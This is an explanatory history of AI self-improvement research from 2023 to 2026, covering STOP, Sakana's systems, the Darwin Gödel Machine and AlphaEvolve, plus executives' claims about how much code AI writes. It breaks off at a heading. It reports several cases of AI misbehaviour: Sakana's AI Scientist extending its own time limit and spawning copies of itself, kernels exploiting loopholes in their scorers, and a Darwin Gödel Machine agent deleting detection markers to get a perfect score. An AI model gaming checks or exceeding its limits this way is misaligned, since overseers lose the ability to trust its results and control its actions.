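Devin mostly worked on its customers' programs, and Cognition's staff decided how to change Devin itself. Other researchers tried to hand that second job to the language model. Between 2023 and 2025 they built programs that edited their own scaffolds, ran machine-learning experiments and wrote up the results, or looked for faster ways to run the computers that train AI. Most of these programs worked by trial and error:

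1. A language model proposes a change to a piece of code.
2. A scoring program runs the changed code and gives it a score.
3. The system keeps the good versions.
4. The model proposes a change to one of those, and the cycle repeats.

Google's architecture search had followed the same cycle in 2017, but its controller could only choose from a fixed list of options. A language model can write any program, so it doesn't need a list.

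The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed a much stricter method in 2003, the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Its code includes a formal description of itself, its computer and its goal, and a procedure that searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, even the proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite will bring it more reward than continuing to search would. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no one managed to build a feasible version until capable language-model agents arrived, and the later systems dropped the proof requirement.

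*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which sounds useful to any coding agent but may confuse one if it was designed for a different setup. Nobody can prove in advance how a language model will respond to such a tool, so researchers have little choice but to try it and look at the score. That gives up Schmidhuber's guarantee, because a score can also rise through luck or a fault in the scoring program.

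### STOP, 2023

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) tried the method on a very small program. Unlike in STaR, which Eric Zelikman had also led, the researchers did not change the model's weights.

They started with an "improver" that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks GPT-4 for several better versions and returns the best. An improver is also a piece of code, so they could give it its own code to improve. To score a new improver, they let it work on *n* practice tasks and averaged the results:

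û(*I*) = (1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ(*I*(*u*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ, *L*))

Here *s*ᵢ is a starting solution to task *i*, *u*ᵢ is the score for that task, *L* is the language model, and *I*(*u*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ, *L*) is the solution that improver *I* returns. If an improver's solutions to five tasks score 55%, 58%, 60%, 62% and 65%, the improver itself scores 60%. Each round applies the latest improver to its own code:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(û, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

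The main practice task was a puzzle about strings of ten 0s and 1s. Each string is labeled by whether a secret set of positions contains an odd number of 1s, but some labels are wrong. The solution has to predict the labels of new strings. GPT-4's first improver scored about 61%, and the average score over five runs rose during the first few rounds.

The researchers then took one of the better improvers and gave it five tasks that had played no part in its development.

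| New task | Starting improver | Improved improver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Making a logical formula true (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two (max-cut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The original puzzle with no wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

These are real gains on new tasks, and they come from a better improver, a part that most self-training methods left unchanged. But the table shows only that the new version was better at improving other programs. As Zelikman and colleagues pointed out, such an improver may not be better at improving itself, so the result does not establish that the gains would compound over successive rounds.

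The gains also depended on GPT-4. With the weaker GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs improved the score by 3% or more, and the average fell. The researchers did not think STOP's scaffolds were better than those designed by experts. Running STOP also cost far more than running the improver it produced, because scoring each new improver meant running it on every practice task.

The paper's subtitle is *Recursively Self-Improving Code Generation*, but the abstract says the method is "not full recursive self-improvement" because the language model does not change. Few announcements from these years stated the limits of their claims so clearly.

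### Sakana's AI Scientist, 2024

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo startup Sakana AI released in August 2024, rewrote experiments rather than itself. Sakana announced "the beginning of a new era in scientific discovery" and said the system could carry out the whole cycle of machine-learning research, with no human intervention after some initial preparation. The company's paper is titled *The AI Scientist: Towards Fully Automated Open-Ended Scientific Discovery* (2024). Because the experiments were about machine learning, a reader could easily conclude that AI had begun doing the research that produces better AI.

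A user writes a template that includes a working program for training and testing a small model. A language model then proposes research ideas and searches a database of papers to check whether the ideas are new. Aider, a coding assistant that runs on a language model, edits the template's program to carry out each idea, in up to five rounds. The system draws charts, writes a paper and reviews it. Neither the language model nor the scaffold changes during this process, so the system is no more skilled when it starts a second batch of papers.

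*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that Sakana's AI Scientist altered the scripts that ran its experiments. In one case it tried to extend the time limit Sakana had set on each experiment instead of making the experiment faster. In another it wrote a script that kept starting new copies of itself.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the first thorough outside test of the system. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They supplied two ideas, and the system added ten. It labelled all 12 as new, although several were well known, including micro-batching, a standard technique for training on a few examples at a time. Its novelty check relied on matching keywords, and it missed existing papers on one of the supplied ideas even though they used exactly the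 same name for it.

Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. In another, the AI Scientist was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one throughout. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The system's reviewer correctly recommended rejecting all seven, but it also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including at least four that human reviewers had accepted.

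Beel and colleagues compared the seven papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but they were impressed by the price. Language model fees came to $42, or $6 per paper. Each paper also took about three and a half hours of human work, mostly by an undergraduate who wrote the template and checked the results. The test covered one topic and one small dataset, so the failure rate might differ elsewhere.

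Sakana's next version no longer needed a template. In March 2025 the company reported that one of the system's papers had passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that a few submissions might be machine-made, but not which ones. The paper described a training technique that did not help. Reviewers scored it 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned.

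This was a modest advance on the papers that Beel and colleagues had read. Sakana's staff had chosen the three submitted papers from a larger batch, and reviewers accepted only one. Workshops accept most submissions, unlike the main conference, and Sakana judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. The accepted paper credited the LSTM network to the wrong researchers.

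### Speed-ups that came from the scoring program

In February 2025 Sakana made a claim more directly connected to self-improvement. Its AI CUDA Engineer rewrote kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. (CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its processors.) According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, the library most AI researchers use. Such a speedup would have made it cheaper to train almost any model, including the models that wrote the kernels.

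Other programmers soon tried the kernels, and one found that a supposedly very fast kernel ran three times slower than the normal one, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found an error in the code. The scoring program was meant to time each kernel and check its answers, but some kernels had got past the check, and a kernel can be extremely fast if it does not have to compute the right answer.

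Sakana admitted the fault within days. In a statement in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised to readers and said it had found further loopholes, strengthened the scoring program and begun to revise its paper.

Trial and error makes this kind of mistake likely. If one proposed kernel in 1,000 exploits a loophole, the chance that a search of 3,000 kernels includes at least one that does is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the loophole gives an impossibly good score, that kernel will win, and the search will base later attempts on it. People therefore have to check the winner more carefully when a search tries more kernels.

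STOP had shown the same problem on a smaller scale. Its scoring program for the string puzzle once reported an accuracy of more than 1,000% because an improver had arranged its answers in an unexpected shape. Suppose the program compares each of 50 answers with all 50 correct labels. If half of those 2,500 comparisons match, dividing by 50 gives an "accuracy" of 2,500%. This error was easy to spot because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, whereas a 100-fold kernel speed-up is surprising but not impossible. Such failures are common enough that NIST, the US standards agency, has warned evaluators about loopholes in automatic grading. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a 104-fold speed-up from a kernel that was reading meaningless data.

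### The Darwin Gödel Machine, May 2025

The Darwin Gödel Machine came closer to literal self-modification than the AI Scientist. Jenny Zhang and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia, Sakana and other institutions, built a coding agent whose task was to edit its own scaffold. They presented it as a step towards AI that could "endlessly improve" and described a future path that "unfolds into endless innovation".

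The first agent was deliberately basic. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, a command line and an editor that could only replace whole files. Each of the 80 rounds went as follows:

1. A program picks an agent from an archive of all the working versions so far. It favours those with high scores but also those that have produced few successors, and every agent has some chance.
2. A model reads the record of a task that the agent attempted and suggests one general improvement.
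3. The agent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The copy attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the corrected version of the benchmark that Cognition had used for Devin. The system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. It gave itself an editor that could change single lines, and it began making several attempts at each task and having a model choose the best one. It also began rejecting any solution that was empty or changed only the test files. Most human designers of coding agents had already made similar improvements. OpenHands, a free agent designed by people, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model.

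A run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The system did not change the model's weights, the benchmark, the rules for choosing agents from the archive or the instructions for suggesting improvements. Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out which parts mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
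| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to recursion. In this version, the agents still changed from round to round, but the original agent wrote every change. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench. Letting the improved agents write the changes added another 11, so more than a third of the total gain seems to have come from having better agents write the changes. That is a stronger result than most of the earlier self-training papers could report.

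There is also some direct evidence that the improver got better. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made all the edits. This is not quite a swap test, since the two versions were soon editing different agents, and the full run cost more than twice as much. The 11-point gap on 200 tasks is also only 22 tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, so at least its success there was not a fluke.

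The Polyglot results also show why a fresh test matters. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller. For SWE-bench, the researchers reported no result on the remaining 300 tasks. The instructions for suggesting improvements also included each task's hidden tests, but the researchers checked the agents' code and found no sign of memorised answers.

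The improvements carried over to some new settings much better than to others. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved there. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the starting agent. Replacing the language model gave similarly mixed results. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With the same model on Polyglot, the evolved agent scored 36.8% and the starting agent 35.6%. So some changes were useful to any model, and others mainly made up for the weaknesses of the model used during evolution.

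In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to stop agents from pretending they had used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the scoring program used to detect this.

### AlphaEvolve, May 2025

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in the same month. It is the strongest of these cases because its results were used in the systems that train Google's Gemini models, which AlphaEvolve itself runs on. VentureBeat's headline, *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, was ambiguous in the same way as the claims about Auto-GPT and Devin. AlphaEvolve wrote code for many purposes, but hardly any of it was code for AlphaEvolve itself.

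Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a cycle that a user starts by providing a working program, even a poor one, marking the parts that may change, and writing a function that scores the result. Two versions of Gemini 2.0 then propose edits, a fast one for quantity and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. A database stores the scored programs and supplies examples for later prompts. AlphaEvolve can also revise some of its own prompts. FunSearch, an earlier system from the same laboratory, changed at most 20 lines and needed millions of proposals, whereas AlphaEvolve could change hundreds of lines and needed only thousands.

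Much of the publicity was about mathematics. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by Volker Strassen's 1969 method. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Across more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Mario Krenn, who leads a research group on AI for science, called the paper "quite spectacular" in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*.

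The engineering results matter more for self-improvement. One concerned Google's data centres, where a scheduler assigns each job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors are half idle, the idle part goes to waste. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. A job that needs half of each scores −3.0, while one that needs 90% of the processing power and 10% of the memory scores about −10.1. The scheduler picks the machine with the highest score, so it tends to choose machines where the job would use similar shares of both. After testing the formula on data that had not guided the search, Google adopted it everywhere and recovered an average of 0.7% of its computing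 capacity.

The other result was a faster kernel for multiplying large matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel splits the matrices into tiles, and AlphaEvolve found better rules for choosing tile sizes, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It did in days what had taken engineers months. The rules also worked on matrix sizes not used in the search, and they could not make the answers wrong because they changed only how the kernel divided up the work.

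This is a real feedback loop, with Gemini helping to train later versions of Gemini, but the gain is small. Making the kernel 23% faster saved 1% of total training time, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time. No speedup of the kernel could have saved more than that.

If AlphaEvolve cut training time by another 1% every year, a training run would take 90.4% of its original time after ten years, so the same computers could do about 10.6% more training. Halving the time would take 69 years, or about 17 years if a new 1% cut came every three months. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, have estimated that the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold each year. At that rate, a 1% saving equals about two and a half days of growth.

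A faster training run produces the same model sooner, not a better one. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with a stronger language model, so Google could use the saved time for more training and improve AlphaEvolve in turn. The researchers called the gains "moderate" and estimated that each round of this feedback loop took months.

People still had to choose the goal and the score, work that is easy to miss in a list of finished results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scores before it produced valid solutions.

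### What followed up to 2026

AlphaEvolve became part of Google's ordinary engineering. Google DeepMind said in *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, that it regularly used the system in designing its next generation of TPUs. AlphaEvolve had also taken two days to find better rules for managing fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. The payments company Klarna reported doubling the training speed of one of its models, a much bigger gain than Google's, perhaps because Klarna's code had received less expert attention. According to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google's cloud customers since July 2026.

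Outsiders could not run AlphaEvolve when Google announced it, but they could copy the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a free version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, using models that anyone can download. Sakana AI also applied the method to a task with a more dependable score. In a 2025 programming contest, it used its ShinkaEvolve system to make code written by its own team run about ten times as fast, after 320 trials that cost about $60.

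Several groups have tried to improve the search itself, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two such successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its descendants, so an agent that scores 30% can take priority over one that scores 40% if its descendants do better. Live-SWE-agent edits its own tools while working on a task, without a long search beforehand.

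Hyperagents, a 2026 system by Jenny Zhang and others, goes further by letting the agent rewrite the procedure that produces new agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits the system with gains in several kinds of work, and Zhang and colleagues reported that improvements to the rewriting procedure carried over from one kind to another. This transfer is better evidence than a rising coding score that a system is getting better at improving itself, although Hyperagents still used language models that other people had trained.

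## Claims about how much code AI writes, 2024 and 2025

AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, a gain Google could measure directly. In the same period, executives quoted far larger percentages for the share of their companies' code that AI wrote. As with Devin, many people took these claims as a sign that AI was beginning to build AI.

Four chief executives made the best-known statements. Sundar Pichai spoke on an earnings call of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Computer Weekly quoted him. Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke at a public event, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta talked on stage at a Meta conference, as GeekWire (2025) reported.

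| Date | Speaker | Words | What the figure covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 October 2024 | Pichai | "more than a quarter of all new code at Google is generated by AI" | new code at Google |
| 10 March 2025 | Amodei | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and perhaps "essentially all of the code" in twelve | a forecast, with no mention of whose code |
| 29 April 2025 | Nadella | "maybe 20, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today" | code in Microsoft's repositories, the stores that hold its projects |
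| 29 April 2025 | Zuckerberg | "maybe half the development" by AI within the next year | a forecast for Meta |

Pichai added that engineers reviewed and accepted the AI's code, but did not explain how Google had counted it. McKenna (2024) presented the figure as an answer to critics who thought technology companies boasted about AI without showing any gain in productivity. The share of code written by AI doesn't measure productivity, though, since it would be the same if the engineers had taken twice as long.

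Nadella's sentence, which includes the phrases "some of our projects" and "probably all written by software", is ambiguous. GeekWire's punctuation makes it a single estimate of 20% to 30%. Crouse (2025), in *Microsoft CEO Nadella*, left out some of the commas, so the sentence can mean that software wrote all of some projects. "Inside of our repos" also suggests old code as well as new. But if a company's code grows by 10% a year and AI writes every new line for a year, AI will have written only 10/110, or 9%, of the total, so Nadella probably meant recent code. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) compares the Google and Microsoft figures and cautions that they are "not the same measurements".

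Amodei's forecast drew the most attention. Fortune (2025) took it to mean 90% of all the code produced. Amodei also said that a programmer would still have to decide what the software should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure. He expected people to become more productive as long as they still did those tasks, but he said AI would eventually take over the tasks too.

Zuckerberg came closest to describing AI that builds AI, because he was talking about the development of Meta's Llama models. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues describe two views of how AI companies use AI in their research. Some observers take it as evidence that fully automated AI research is on the way, and others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, lean towards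 the first view and cite the share of Anthropic's code written by AI in support. Much of the disagreement depends on what that kind of figure measures, and on how much faster research goes when code takes little effort to write.

### Three counts of the same week

Companies count AI's share of code in several ways. One method covers autocomplete, which suggests the rest of a line while a programmer types. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* (2024) divided the number of characters engineers accepted from such suggestions by the total they accepted or typed, excluding pasted text. By that count, AI supplied half of the characters in June 2024, four months before Pichai's figure of "more than a quarter". Google's use of AI is very unlikely to have halved in between, so Pichai was almost certainly using a different count.

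A company can also trace who wrote each line it merges into its main code base. GitHub's figure is for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started more than 40% of them in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

Suppose a team merges ten changes in a week, totaling 1,000 lines of 50 characters each. An agent drafts nine of the ten changes, and engineers then rewrite parts of them. In the finished code, 600 lines are the agent's and 400 are the engineers'. Of the 20,000 characters in the engineers' lines, they typed 14,000 and accepted 6,000 from autocomplete.

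| What the company counts | Calculation | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| characters accepted from autocomplete | 6,000 of 20,000 | 30% |
| lines merged | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |
| changes begun by an agent | 9 of 10 | 90% |

All three figures are correct. The autocomplete count leaves out the agent's 600 lines because the agent did not use autocomplete. The line count treats 6,000 characters that the engineers only accepted as the engineers' own work. The count of changes treats a draft as entirely the agent's work even if people partly rewrote it. If the company could trace every character, AI's share would be 36,000 of 50,000, or 72%. If the agent had also written 3,000 lines of scripts that the team used once and threw away, its share of all lines would be 3,600 of 4,000, or 90% again.

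None of these numbers measures how long the work would have taken without AI. The team may have spent most of the week on its own 400 lines, or on reading the agent's 600. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, proposes tracking other measures, including how researchers divide their time and how much of a company's research spending goes to capital rather than labour.

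### Amdahl's law

Writing code is only part of AI research, so even a complete takeover of coding would speed up research by a limited amount. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made the general argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose coding takes 30% of research time and becomes free. Then *p* is 0.3, *p*/*s* is zero, and research goes 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. A project that took 100 days now takes 70, which people spend choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean.

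| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |

If coding took up 30% of the work before AI made it ten times as fast, making it instantaneous would hardly speed up the work further. If AI already does 90% of the work ten times as fast, making that share instantaneous would nearly double the overall speed. So the first tasks that a laboratory automates bring modest gains, and the last few could bring very large ones. The same limit applied when AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel that took up only about 5% of Gemini's training time.

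The formula assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, so it may overestimate or underestimate the speed-up. More code needs more review. If coding takes no time but reviewing rises from 10% to 20% of the original time, the overall speed-up falls from 1.43 to 1.25. Anthropic reported in 2026 that human review had become a new bottleneck as the company merged more code. But faster coding also lets researchers try experiments they would never have had time to program, and AI may speed up the other 70% of the work.

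### METR's trial of experienced developers

A more direct way to find out whether AI saves time is to give people real work and time them. METR did this in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The trial went as follows:

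1. The developers listed 246 tasks that their projects needed anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The tasks took about two hours on average.
2. The researchers decided at random, task by task, whether the developer could use AI.
3. When the developers could use AI, they chose their own tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise they worked without any generative AI.
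4. They recorded their screens and reported their times, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

If the choice had not been random, developers would have used AI only on the tasks that suited it, and those might have been easier from the start.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR asked for forecasts predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

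The recordings partly explain the slowdown. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, so they had less useful information to get from a model, and the projects had high standards that nobody had fully written down.

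The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% more time. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor, and the one who had used it for more than 50 hours did get faster. METR stressed that the result is weak evidence about beginners, new projects or later models. The developers had just done the work themselves and still got the direction of the effect wrong, so other people's impressions of how much AI helps them are probably unreliable too.

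### The 2026 update

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, and reported in February 2026 that its estimate had changed from a slowdown to a speedup. Ten of the original developers returned, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect, but the slowdown had apparently gone for the returning developers.

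METR also warned that it could no longer trust its study design. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long each task had taken.

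A trial can miss a real gain if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up. For example, if ten tasks would each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 1.5 hours out of 10, or 15%. If the developers submit only the other seven tasks, the trial will find no saving. METR therefore thought that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, though it could not say by how much, and began redesigning the experiment.

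### More code and more software

Two studies from 2026 measured output instead of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is better evidence than a count of lines because it includes a check on quality. But the order gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller changes, and a count of changes alone can't rule that out.

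Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Amdahl's law suggests one possible explanation. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the whole release process became 1.3 times as fast, coding would have made up about 36% of the original work. This estimate is rough, because 180% is the top of the range and more activity isn't the same as faster work. Still, the gap is large enough to show that an AI system can write far more code without users getting much more software.

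### Amodei's forecast, checked

Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 and essentially all of it by March 2026. The September forecast was far too high for the software industry as a whole. AI generated 50% of Google's new code that autumn, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). That is less than half of Amodei's 90%, even though it includes code that AI only assisted.

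In October 2025 Amodei said that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. That month, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) that the forecast had failed on a straightforward reading. Greenblatt added that 90% might be right for some teams, or on a looser count that included throwaway code.

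Anthropic's later figures fit that conclusion. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, put AI's share of code across the company at "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). Four months later, AI's share of the lines merged into production was a little over 80%. Anthropic explained in a footnote that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is cautious because Anthropic can't trace the origin of every line, and some of the untraced lines came from ordinary code generators rather than people.

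By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged, according to a company statement quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). On the stricter count, Amodei's company took between 14 and 20 months to reach the level he had expected within six. The rest of the industry was still behind, with Google's share at 75% in April 2026.

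Amodei's forecast was therefore early, but by less than many critics assumed at the time. Claude had written only a few per cent of Anthropic's code before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, a couple of weeks before he spoke.

### Anthropic's report, June 2026

*When AI builds itself*, the report in which Anthropic published the 80% figure, has the most detailed evidence from inside an AI company. It also reports that the typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but its introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. The two comparisons can't both come to exactly eight, because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose in 2025.

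Anthropic cautioned that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Even if coding had become eight times as fast, and had previously taken 30% of research time, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of only 1.36 times. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is also far below eight times.

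Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without AI. If they were doing the same work as before, AI would have had to take over at least three quarters of it, since 1/(1 − 0.75) is 4. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower and cited METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

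Some of the extra output was work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned anyone to them for that long. Such work can be valuable without saving that much time.

The report's evidence on research matters more for self-improvement, because research takes up most of the time that faster coding doesn't save. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing fixed tests. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped the program up by an average of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.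 Anthropic cautioned that the speed-up depends on how slow the starting program is, so it does not carry over to real training runs.

In another experiment, agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 worth of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

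Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose what to do next. It took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step. The judge preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These moments favored the model because the researcher was known to have chosen badly. In 127 others, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

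Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from about 1% in the spring. "Leading" means completing work with only high-level human supervision. The 26% share was far below the share of code that Claude wrote at the time.

Six months after Pichai announced that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, and people remained involved. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini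 releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next models, which is a much weaker claim than a closed loop.

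## Executives' claims in 2025 that AI had begun improving itself

Koray Kavukcuoglu made his remark in late 2026, when AI was already generating most of Google's new code. Three better-known executives had spoken in 2025 of AI improving itself, with much less evidence. They were Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011; Sam Altman of OpenAI; and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Each was describing something different, though their statements sound alike.

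### Schmidt in April

At an event held on 11 April 2025 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank he had founded, Schmidt said that computers "are now doing self-improvement" and no longer had to listen to people. According to City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control*, he called the process recursive self-improvement. He described AI that forms hypotheses, tests them in robotic laboratories and learns from the results without human input.

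His evidence was much weaker than his claim. In the partial transcript *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, he says AI was generating roughly 10 to 20% of the code in the research programs of laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If coding would otherwise have taken 30% of the researchers' time, and they spent no time on the code AI wrote, their research would have gone only about 3 to 6% faster. The figure also doesn't show whether the AI-written code made later models better at writing code.

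Schmidt said the industry believed that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year. A year later people were still directing and checking the work, even where AI wrote most of the code.

By December Schmidt had changed his account. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) reports that at a Harvard forum he defined recursive self-improvement as AI "learning on its own" and then said, "This is not true today." He now expected it within four years.

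### Altman in June

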